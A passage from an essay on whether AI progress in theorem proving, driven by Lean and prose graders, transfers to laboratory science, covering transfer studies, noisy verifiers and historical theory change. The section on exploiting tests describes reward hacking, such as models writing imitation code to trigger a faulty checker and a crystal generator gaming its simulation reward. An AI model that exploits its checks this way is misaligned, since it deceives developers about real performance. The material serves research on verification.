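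Systems in both later batches wrote their answers as ordinary mathematical papers. OpenAI's June entry used only one short prompt per problem, which asked for a complete and rigorous proof and didn't mention Lean. By 2026, then, a general model could prove many research lemmas without anyone setting up a proof assistant for it.

These were still problems that someone else had found and phrased precisely. The organisers' first paper, *First Proof* (2026), describes the test as covering only the final and best-specified stage of mathematical research. Scores are far lower when nobody knows whether a short proof exists. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, chosen for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other models solved none. This test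 required proofs in Lean, so part of the budget went on formalization, but the choice of problems probably explains more of the gap.

### Checkers that read prose

The models may still have learned with a checker. Many mathematical problems have a numerical answer, which software can compare with the correct one even if the working is in prose. A language model can also grade a whole prose proof, and its grade can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2 this way in 2025. It used experts' marks to train one model to grade proofs, then used that model's grades as the reward for a model that wrote proofs.

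OpenAI and Google have published little about how they trained their strongest provers, so outsiders can't tell how much training with Lean, numerical answers or graders of this kind contributed to those models' ability. The prose results weaken the claim that AI can prove theorems only with Lean, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that AI learns best where its work can be graded.

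A grader that reads prose is much less reliable than Lean. Scientific American reports that models will cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, referees in the second batch found that the systems tended to work through the routine steps meticulously and gloss over the hardest one, sometimes with only a reference to "standard arguments". One would expect this habit in a model rewarded in training for satisfying a fallible grader, but it isn't proof of such training, since people write papers like that too.

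*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines a case from the first batch. One of Aletheia's two answers to Problem 7 contained a well-hidden error, and the rest of the answer depended on it. An automatic checker using GPT-5.4 had trouble refuting the faulty step because counterexamples are hard to find online. It was also likely to flag an assumption that specialists leave unstated by convention. The researchers had to cut the answer down to its faulty part and state the assumption explicitly before they could test whether the checker would find the real error.

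*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a method meant to make these checkers more dependable, in which a model rewrites a prose proof in a more structured form before checking it. The researchers used the First Proof referees' reports as the correct verdicts and blocked the project's website so that the checker could not look them up. They also added a step to confirm that a proof addresses the assigned problem, similar to checking that a Lean statement means what its author intended.

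Prose graders matter for empirical science because they can work in any field where people write answers. A model can grade a proposed experiment against written criteria, and developers can train another model on the grades. A grader that reads a plan for a drug trial can detect faults such as a missing control group, but it can't determine whether the drug works. Training against such a grader should improve the plans, at least in the respects that experts can judge by reading them.

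### Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

Researchers can test for transfer directly by training a model on mathematics alone and measuring how its other abilities change. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) began with a survey of more than 20 openly available reasoning models with impressive mathematics scores. The survey tested them on other kinds of reasoning, including science questions, programming and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions.

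To compare the models, they defined a Transferability Index:

TI = 100 × Δ*R*(other) / Δ*R*(maths)

Δ*R* is the average relative improvement over the model that the developers started from. If a model's mathematics scores rise by 40% and its scores on other reasoning tasks rise by 10%, the index is 25, because the second gain is 25% of the first. If the other scores fall, the index is negative. Some models also improved in other fields, while others gained nothing there or got worse.

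The developers had trained these models on different data and by different methods, so the survey could not show what caused the variation. Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on a single model, Qwen3-14B, which they trained only on mathematical problems. They trained one version to imitate written solutions and another by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Reinforcement learning generally improved the model in other fields too, whereas imitation often made it worse at tasks outside mathematics.

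Their explanation is that imitation changes the model's internal workings and word choice much more than reinforcement learning does. This fits the policy gradient, which makes the model's own successful attempts more likely rather than training it to match someone else's writing. The explanation is encouraging for transfer beyond mathematics, because reinforcement learning is also the method that benefits most from an automatic checker.

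Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, studied which fields benefit from training in other fields. They assembled Guru, a collection of about 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six areas: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and questions about tables. They then used reinforcement learning to train the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model Qwen2.5.

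The model readily improved at mathematics, programming and science when it trained on problems from another area, but it improved substantially at logic, simulation and tables only when it trained on problems of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Qwen2.5 had been pretrained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reasoning training could bring out abilities it already had. Its pretraining had included much less logic, simulation and tabular material.

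If they are right, what looks like transfer comes partly from pretraining, which supplies the ability in several fields. Practice in one field then makes that ability easier to use in the others. Practice in mathematics would therefore do little for work that people seldom write about in detail. That work may include some laboratory skills, such as knowing when a cell culture looks unhealthy, but no experiment of this kind has tested them.

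Cheng and colleagues also found that selecting training problems by difficulty improved the model's performance in the area it was practising but reduced transfer to other areas. AlphaProof's scheduler uses an elaborate form of this selection, giving priority to problems at the edge of what the system can do. The best way to train a prover may therefore not be the best way to train a general researcher.

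These experiments show that transfer from mathematics can happen, but they used models from 2024 and 2025 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Those models are far weaker than the systems that proved the theorems of 2026, so the results reveal little about how much transfer occurs in the newer systems. The "science" in Guru also consists of written questions with known answers, so an improvement there doesn't show that a model would be better at doing experiments. Training a leading model without mathematics would be a better test, but it would be extremely expensive.

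### Signs of a common cause

A simpler kind of evidence is that scores in very different subjects tend to rise together. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) in one number, relies on this. It assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is about

σ(α_b × (*C*_m − *D*_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

Here *C* is the model's general capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. With α = 1, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. If the model's capability rises by one point, its score on that benchmark rises to 73%, and its score on a benchmark two points harder rises from 12% to 27%. A model has the same *C* whether the benchmark is about algebra or biology, so the formula would fit badly if the two subjects required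 unrelated abilities.

In 2025 Greg Burnham, a researcher at the institute that publishes the index, analysed the scores without assuming a single capability. One general factor still accounted for much of the variation. The next largest pattern separated models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at mathematics and images from models with the opposite profile. Burnham named this pattern "Claudiness" because Claude models consistently had the first profile. Mathematics scores therefore generally rise with other scores, but models of similar general strength still differ in mathematics.

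Burnham also saw that the general factor could exist because skills generalize or because companies are working on every popular benchmark at once. In the second case, a biology score rises because a company paid for training in biology, and it would stop rising if the company stopped paying. Scores in mathematics and biology would still be correlated, but learning to solve mathematical problems would not bring an AI any closer to solving biological ones.

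Changes in the pace of progress provide some evidence for the second explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on three of four measures of capability sped up around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on this set-up. If so, progress can fail to speed up even on a programming test when companies don't train models for its conditions.

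Individual companies show a similar pattern. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, argues that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company had one such speedup, and nostalgebraist suspects that both came from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, one method raised scores in many subjects, but so far it has worked best where answers are easy to check.

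Pretraining is a better candidate for a truly general cause, because the text it uses covers every subject that people write about. Its usual measure is the loss:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | everything before *x*ᵢ)

The sum runs over the *N* tokens of a text that the model did not see in training, and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The better the model predicts the text, the lower the loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. A fall in the loss is therefore an improvement that didn't come from training with a proof checker.

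In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the probability that the models gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year on average before February 2026 and has grown by about 17% a year since.

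The timing fits a common cause quite well, since AI began to solve some of the hardest research problems around May 2026. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which is more like formal mathematics than like a laboratory notebook. Its record doesn't include the loss on text about biology or chemistry.

The improvement may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then caught up all at once using the research it had accumulated and plenty of spare computing power. If so, the loss should soon go back to falling more slowly. gw is not certain that this happened but considers it the default explanation. A sudden improvement in pretraining would also support a common cause for the results of 2026, and gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that the model that solved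 Navier–Stokes was one of those pretrained after the change.

The loss, measured on code, is the sharpest recent sign of a general improvement, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of capability, did not speed up along with it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR's hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use a long output. A model that predicts the next token much better may therefore not be correspondingly better at tasks that require thousands of tokens of reasoning.

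### From written tests to laboratory work

Even a perfect correlation between mathematics and biology benchmarks would be little evidence of skill at laboratory work, because most such benchmarks are written tests. Whoever writes a test question has already decided which facts matter, but a scientist in the laboratory has to notice that a reading looks odd and decide whether to trust the instrument. A model could improve at every written test without improving at this, and the general factor would look just as strong.

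Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that scores in mathematics have a correlation of 0.9 with scores on written science tests, and that the written tests have a correlation of 0.5 with success in the laboratory. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that mathematics has a correlation of 0.45 with laboratory success. In fact the two figures allow any value within

0.9 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.5²))

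which is anything from about 0.07 to about 0.83. At the bottom of that range, a mathematics score would be almost useless for predicting laboratory success. Only measurements of laboratory work itself can narrow the range.

Correlations between benchmarks can also be high just because both scores rise over time. Chatbot use has risen too, and it would correlate with biology scores without explaining them. It would be more useful to compare models released within the same few months and see whether those that are better at mathematics are also better at practical laboratory tasks. Few benchmarks make this possible. BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, comes closer, with 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data and handling everyday laboratory science.

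## How does an experiment differ from a proof checker?

An experiment can give an AI system feedback on its ideas, much as Lean gives feedback on proofs. But the feedback usually costs more, arrives later and contains more errors, and it is often unclear what a failure means. These differences matter much more for some experiments than for others. A biochemist can find out within days whether a compound blocks an enzyme, whereas astronomers took about two thousand years to measure stellar parallax, which ancient critics of a moving Earth had asked for.

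### What makes a task easy to train on

Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the easier a task's answers are to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. The table shows how they apply to Lean and to an assay, a standard laboratory test. Many assays use a plastic plate with 96 small wells, each holding a separate sample.

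| Wei's property | Lean | A 96-well assay |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good answer is | Yes, once they agree on the formal statement | Usually, for the quantity it measures |
| Checking is fast | Seconds for a short proof | Days or weeks |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes, given enough computers | Yes, given enough plates, materials and staff |
| Results have little noise | Almost none | Errors in both directions |
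| Answers get a graded score | No, only pass or fail | Yes |

An assay has one advantage over a proof checker, which is that it can measure partial success. It can distinguish a compound that blocks an enzyme by 40% from one that blocks it by 5%, and the first is a better starting point.

Many scientific claims are much harder to check than a proof or a compound. Wei's example is the advice to eat only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose this diet in a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

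Wei's evidence for his law is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei notes, hard-to-verify benchmarks rarely become popular, so there are few well-known hard-to-verify tasks to compare against.

Publication figures offer a different, though indirect, test. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted the papers listed on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work before journals publish it. Between January and August 2026, listings were 33.5% higher than a year earlier in mathematics and 16.5% higher in physics, but only 2.6% higher in experimental nuclear physics. One would expect this pattern if AI helps most where checking takes little time or money. However, few experiments that began in 2026 could have led to a paper by August, and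 the figures include incorrect papers.

AI systems that do research without people also depend heavily on checks that are easy to run. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found only nine systems that complete the whole cycle of discovery. Seven use a checker that runs on a computer. Physical experiments have validated only one of the nine, a 2020 materials-research system named CAMEO.

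*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a result requires almost no resources, with biomedicine, where AI systems must learn from "sparse, delayed, and noisy feedback". This means that results are few, take days or months to arrive, and are not fully reliable.

### A year of results

A computer that runs one check per second produces about 31.5 million results a year. A laboratory that runs one 96-well plate a week produces 4,992 (52 × 96), or about 6,300 times fewer. Some of those wells also have to hold controls, which are samples with known correct results.

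AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal statements. A lab running one 96-well plate a week, with one candidate per well, would take about 16,000 years to test that many candidates once.

A laboratory can buy more plates, but this doesn't shorten the wait for each result. Reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds, and each round needs the results of the one before. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to propose new crystals over 750 rounds, using a simulation to score the 64 candidates in each. If each round had needed a week in the laboratory, training would have taken more than 14 years, no matter how many plates the laboratory could run at once.

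Robots increase the number of results but can narrow their range. *Drug Discovery AI Has A Ground Truth Problem* (Hudson, 2026) points out that laboratory automation works best when a few standard steps run at high volume. Changing one cell line in a thousand ways reveals a lot about those cells, but not whether the results hold in other tissues or in patients. Hudson runs a company that produces biological data and so has an interest in concluding that more is needed, but the point about automation is reasonable.

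Delay also makes it harder to learn which decision caused a result. If a drug fails in a three-year trial, the cause could be the choice of protein to target, the molecule, the dose or the choice of patients, and the trial may not reveal which. The policy gradient deals with this problem by averaging over many attempts, which is feasible for proofs but not for three-year trials. Lean also reports which step of a proof failed.

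### How far to trust a positive result

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 candidate drugs works, and that an assay accepts 80% of those that work and 5% of those that don't. Most of the candidates that pass the assay won't work. The table shows what happens to 100,000 candidates over three rounds of testing, assuming that errors are independent across rounds. Only candidates that pass a round go on to the next.

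| | Candidates that work | Candidates that don't | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| After one pass | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| After two passes | 64 | 250 | 20% |
| After three passes | 51 | 12 | 80% |

Most candidates that pass the experiment once are still useless, because useless candidates are so common at the start that the 5% of them that pass far outnumber the 80% of working candidates that pass. Each pass multiplies the odds that a candidate works by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a pass is if the candidate works than if it doesn't. Here the ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. The odds start at 1 to 999, so one pass raises them to 16 to 999, and three passes raise them to 16³ to 999, or about 4 to 1. The proof checker Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, so its likelihood ratio is very large and one pass is enough.

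In this example, retesting in the second and third rounds adds only about 5,400 tests to the original 100,000. But the three rounds together discard 49 of the 100 drugs that work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) emphasises such losses, because valid solutions to hard discovery problems are rare and discarding one may lose an important discovery.

If a laboratory tests 5,000 such candidates in a year, about five of them would work. After retests on four more plates, it would probably end up with two or three of those five and perhaps one false positive. Many laboratories would be very happy with that, so a noisy assay can be very useful for finding drugs even if it provides far too few results to train a model.

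The calculation is too pessimistic for well-chosen candidates. If 1 in 10 works instead of 1 in 1,000, a candidate that passes once has a 64% chance of working. An AI system that has learned enough chemistry from its reading to propose better candidates therefore makes a pass on the same assay much more reliable.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

The assumption that errors are independent is often false. Some assays measure a reaction by the light it gives off, so a compound that glows by itself can pass every time without affecting the reaction. Suppose that 1% of the useless candidates glow, and that the assay accepts about 4% of the others at random. The assay's overall false-positive rate is still 5%. But after three rounds, about 1,000 glowing compounds remain alongside the 51 drugs that work, so only about 5% of the survivors work, compared with 80% if all the errors are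 random. More rounds would lower this share, because each would discard more of the working drugs and none of the glowing compounds.

The remedy is to use a different kind of test, such as weighing the reaction's products, which would give glowing compounds no special advantage.

Simulations can have both random and shared errors. Docking programs, which estimate how well a drug molecule fits a protein, can give different scores for the same pair. *PMO-Dock* (2026) found that three separate runs gave more stable results than one more thorough run, and agreed closely with a procedure that takes much more computation. But all the runs use the same simplified model of the molecule and the protein, so if that model is wrong about a certain kind of molecule, averaging the runs will not correct the error.

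### Training on a noisy test

A test that says little about a single candidate can still train a model, because training averages over many results. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when a checker makes random errors. In their mathematical model, the direction of learning depends on

*J* = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

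The assay in the example has *J* = 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, while a perfect checker has *J* = 1. If *J* is positive, right answers earn more reward than wrong ones on average, so the model gradually favours them. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and if *J* is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. As long as *J* stays positive and the model sometimes produces a right answer, random errors therefore slow learning but don't prevent it. In experiments with programming tasks, the direction of learning changed at *J* = 0, as predicted.

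Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers in *Checking the Checkers* and broadly agree, but found that random errors can also lower a model's final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. Laboratory budgets are fixed too, and random errors can slow training severely when right answers are rare.

Suppose, for example, that some chemical feature doubles a candidate's chance of working, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. A model should learn to favour that feature. But the assay accepts 5.08% of candidates without it and 5.15% of those with it, a difference that is easy to mistake for chance. For the difference to be twice its standard error (its typical random variation), the number of tests needed for each kind of candidate is

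*n* = 4 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates. The assay needs about 690,000 tests of each kind, which would take 276 years at one plate a week. A perfect check needs about 12,000 of each kind, and at one check per second it would finish in under seven hours.

The same assay works well for less obscure questions. If the feature raises the chance of success from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10, the formula gives about 190 tests of each kind, or four plates in total. Much everyday science resembles this case, because researchers test modest variations on something that already works. In such cases, a month of laboratory work can be enough for a model to learn something useful.

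### How a model learns to exploit a test

A model can learn to exploit consistent errors but not random ones. In the example with glowing compounds, the assay accepts a working drug 80% of the time and a glowing compound every time, and glowing compounds are about ten times as common as working drugs. A model trained on this assay would therefore learn to propose glowing compounds, even though *J* was 0.75 at the start. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the average reward can keep rising while performance on the real task declines, so a developer who looks only at the reward will think training is going well.

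Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect under controlled conditions. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which software can always compute the right answer, and deliberately added errors to the checker:

- When the checker made random errors, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as good.
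- When it rejected right answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and then improved normally.
- When it accepted answers that were nearly right, the models soon got a reward for almost every attempt. Good attempts no longer earned more than average, so learning stalled.
- When it accepted any answer that contained a particular word, the outcome depended on the word.

When the word "Certainly" triggered the checker's error, the model mostly continued to do the arithmetic and added the word at the start. When "python" triggered it, the model learned to write imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 85.6% after training with an accurate checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The "python" error can be very rare at first and still ruin the model, so measuring a test's false-positive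 rate before training is not a sufficient safeguard.

The false-positive rate can also change because the model changes. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI checker that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. If the example assay's rate rose from 5% to above 80% in this way, *J* would become negative and further training would make the model worse.

The crystal generator of Prakash and colleagues is a scientific case. They wanted new crystals that are stable, or nearly so, meaning that the atoms could not release much energy by rearranging into other substances. The reward came from a fast simulation that estimated a crystal's energy and compared it with the energies of known substances made from the same elements. The model found a weakness in each version of this reward:

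1. At first, lower energy always earned more reward. The model turned to a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compounds whose energies the simulation wrongly put far too low.
2. The researchers capped the reward. The model then drifted toward combinations of elements with few known substances, where a crystal looks stable because it has almost nothing to compete with.
3. The researchers stopped giving either reward or penalty for those combinations. The model drifted further into them, mostly by rearranging the atoms of single elements. One of its "new materials" was ordinary magnesium in a different packing, and 53.5% of the crystals that passed the field's standard benchmark were of this kind.
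4. The researchers penalised single-element crystals, whose share of the successes fell to 0.4%.

The benchmark would not have revealed the problem with magnesium. People had to look at the crystals to realise that they were not interesting. The survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) warns of the same danger in drug design, where a model may find molecules that score well but are unstable, toxic or hard to make.

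Lean has an equivalent weakness, since a model can prove a mistranslated statement that is easier than the real problem. A reader can find that fault by inspecting the statement, but finding the fault in an assay may take another experiment.

### When simulations and data can replace experiments

The crystal project is also evidence that a simulation can be a good enough substitute. After the repairs, 45.5% of the model's proposals were stable or nearly stable, new, and distinct from one another, up from 13.4%. Prakash and colleagues then tested a sample with density functional theory, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation that was not used in the reward. It confirmed 63 of the 67 claims of stability for which enough competing substances were known. Thousands of fast, imperfect checks followed by a few careful ones can therefore work well.

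The calculation could not determine whether 21 other crystals were stable because too few of their competitors were known. About a quarter of the final model's successes were crystals of this kind. A more accurate simulation would not help until someone identified the missing competitors. Stability in a simulation also doesn't guarantee that anyone can make the crystal.

Existing data can replace some experiments too. Wei observes that effort spent in advance can make later checks easy, as when a teacher writes an answer key. Hudson gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. It depended on the Protein Data Bank, a large public collection of measured structures. Measuring those structures was slow, but it was already done, so a computer could immediately compare a prediction with the measured structure.

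Hudson argues that no comparable collection exists for the steps that delay most new drugs, such as finding which proteins drive a disease. Published papers usually omit most of the raw measurements, and health records contain little about what happens in a patient's tissues. Better AI cannot recover measurements nobody made, but a government or company could pay for more data.

### What a failed prediction refutes

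Even a precise and repeatable experiment may not settle whether a hypothesis is true. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem explained why in 1906. A hypothesis *H* rarely implies a particular observation *O* by itself. It does so only together with auxiliary assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, for example that the instrument works and the sample is pure:

(*H* and *A*₁ and … and *A*ₙ) implies *O*

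If *O* doesn't occur, at least one of the statements on the left is false, but we can't deduce which one. A scientist can always keep the hypothesis by giving up an assumption.

Hudson's account of missing proteins is a modern example. When a test does not detect a protein in a tissue, the protein may be absent. Or the method may not have targeted it, the instrument may have been unable to detect it, the sample preparation may have destroyed it, or the reference database may have left out that version of it. An AI system that treated every negative result as proof of absence would draw many false conclusions about biology.

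Positive results also depend on assumptions. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes how the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams claimed in 1924 to have confirmed a prediction of Einstein's general relativity about light leaving a massive star. The prediction was right, but both his measurements and his theoretical assumptions were flawed.

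Proofs in Lean rest on assumptions too, but these are few, and almost every proof shares them. Cornelio and colleagues point out that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms, since even quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other. They conclude that AlphaProof's training method cannot carry over to science in general.

Duhem's problem is less serious when scientists have tested their assumptions well. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true and its prediction rests on five independent assumptions, each 95% likely. The probability that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If, for simplicity, the prediction fails exactly when the hypothesis or any assumption is false, a failure lowers the hypothesis's probability from 50% to about 18%. If the laboratory had first run controls that made each assumption 99.5% likely, a failure would lower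 it from 50% to about 2%, which most scientists would treat as a refutation.

Routine experiments can often distinguish a failed candidate from a faulty test. If a drug known to work succeeds on the same plate where a candidate fails, the chemicals and the instrument are probably fine. An AI system could run such controls too, but they would leave fewer wells for new candidates.

Controls are less help when the disputed assumption is part of a large theory. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Michael Nielsen*, 2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen discusses the 1887 experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley. Physicists then believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether. If the Earth moved through the ether, light should take slightly longer to travel in some directions than in others, but Michelson and Morley found no such effect.

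At the time, leading physicists concluded from this result only that some theories of the ether were wrong, though textbooks often present it as proof that the ether doesn't exist. The Earth might have dragged the ether along with it, for instance, so in the 1920s one physicist repeated the measurement on a mountain, where the dragging might be weaker. Michelson believed in the ether for the rest of his life. This is an example of underdetermination, in which the available evidence fits more than one theory.

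### Theories that take decades to judge

In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (2026), Patel bases a broader argument on such cases. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but it can take decades or centuries to find out whether a major theory is right. In the meantime, the better theory may make worse predictions. He gives several historical examples.

When Copernicus published his Sun-centred theory in 1543, Ptolemy's older Earth-centred system was more accurate, according to Patel, so a checker that rewarded accurate predictions would have favoured Ptolemy. The new theory wasn't simpler either, because it needed more epicycles, the small circles that astronomers added to make orbits fit. It did explain naturally why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and it implied that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which Galileo saw in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's rival theory, in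 which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, implied both too. A moving Earth should also make nearby stars appear to shift over the year. Critics of a Sun-centred theory had raised this objection in ancient Greece, and nobody measured the shift until 1838.

In the 1840s Uranus was not following the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory, by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century. Astronomers again proposed an unknown planet, which they called Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915.

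The astronomers who looked for Vulcan were acting reasonably. If, as in the earlier calculation, a theory and each of its five assumptions are 95% likely before a prediction fails, the failure lowers the theory's probability only to about 81%. An assumption was therefore more likely to be wrong than the theory, both when astronomers looked for Neptune and when they looked for Vulcan. A reward based on the outcome would have encouraged blaming an assumption in the first case, because Neptune was found, and punished it in the second, because Vulcan does not exist.

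In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all the elements are whole numbers. Most measurements fitted, but chlorine's weight was about 35.5. His supporters suspected impurities, but no chemical process could remove them, and better measurements gave 35.46, which is not a simple fraction. Almost a century later, scientists discovered that an element can be a mixture of isotopes, atoms with different weights but the same chemistry. Prout had been largely right about the individual isotopes, although more precise data had made his idea look worse.

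Patel concludes that nobody can easily build a training loop for major conceptual breakthroughs. His examples support this well, but such breakthroughs are a small part of science, and many of the questions in his examples could be answered quickly. Le Verrier calculated where astronomers should point a telescope, and they could soon see whether a planet was there. An AI system trained on such questions could do much of a field's work without ever being rewarded for a major breakthrough. It would fail to automate the whole field only if the field needed such a breakthrough and people still had to supply it.

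*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) separates two difficulties that Patel's argument combines. In the first, a test exists but is slow or expensive, so money or better instruments can help, as they did with measuring the tiny shift of the stars. In the second, no existing test can detect a new concept's value because its uses have yet to appear. In 1543, for example, a telescope would not have helped anyone recognise that Copernicus's theory would later fit together with Newton's gravity.

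Existing data can sometimes quickly test even a revolutionary theory. The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was already known when Einstein finished general relativity, so he could check his theory against it without a new experiment. Such data are less useful for training today's models, because the text they are trained on already includes the solutions to famous puzzles. A developer could train a model only on older texts and see whether it finds the later theory, but there have been few scientific revolutions to use as training examples.

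Human scientists have also made progress without decisive tests, as Patel emphasises. For example, astronomers accepted that the Earth moves long before stellar parallax was first measured in 1838. Patel attributes such progress to a mixture of judgement and rules of thumb that nobody understands well enough to turn into a reward. But scientists such as Einstein did not learn their judgement by being rewarded for earlier revolutions. AI systems might acquire similar judgement by reading scientific arguments or working on smaller problems, though there is little evidence yet on how good it would be.

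In the interview, Patel wonders whether developers could give AI systems a general taste for qualities such as simplicity. Nielsen replies that no fixed procedure will be enough, because science gets stuck precisely where the methods that worked before stop working. He thinks progress then depends on many people trying different ideas. This applies to human scientists as much as to AI systems, and it makes variety among researchers important.

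Patel likewise thinks that a community of AI scientists would need members who stubbornly pursue different theories, sometimes for decades. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce this kind of variety. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, even when several kinds of answer are equally right, training eventually leaves only the one that was most common at the start. Developers can counteract this. Prakash and colleagues, for example, added two terms to their reward to discourage repetition, which made their model propose a wider range of crystals. But the variety of crystals is much easier to measure than whether two scientists are pursuing usefully different theories.

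## Can finding conjectures and building models carry over to science?

Lean gives much cleaner feedback than experiments, which is a good reason to doubt that success in mathematics will carry over to empirical science. A mathematician could reply that Lean checks only the proof, which is the last part of the job. Someone first has to pick a question, notice a pattern, guess the general rule behind it and often invent the concepts needed to state it, and Lean gives no feedback on these steps. If AI systems can now do mathematical research, they may have learned these skills without a checker, and chemists and biologists need the same skills.

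Bessis (2026), a mathematician, writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that one of his best theorems was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it simple to express. He later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation, but he considers the definitions the better work.

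Finding a conjecture also resembles empirical work. A mathematician computes examples, looks for a pattern and tests it on more examples, and the pattern can fail at any point. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, but at 40 it gives 41 × 41. An AI system with good judgement about which patterns to trust would be useful in a laboratory.

However, this reply works only if the AI systems did these things themselves. When a person proves a hard theorem, we can infer a lot about their judgement, because people rarely reach such proofs without it. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, point out that AI weakens this inference. A model can produce a correct proof without trying special cases and generalizing from them, as people usually do, so it may be able to prove a theorem without the reasoning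 people use to discover and understand the proof. Klowden and Tao also wrote, in March 2026, that fully autonomous AI could not yet settle deep conjectures. That soon changed, which made the difference between proving a theorem and understanding it more important. To find out whether AI can propose good conjectures, we have to look at cases where it tried.

### Who found the conjectures

Computer programs have suggested conjectures for decades. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions Graffiti, a 1980s program that found patterns in networks that later proved useful in chemistry, and the Ramanujan Machine, which proposed surprisingly simple formulas for mathematical constants. The paper adds that most AI conjectures are trivial, already known or false, and that human experts still decide which ones to pursue.

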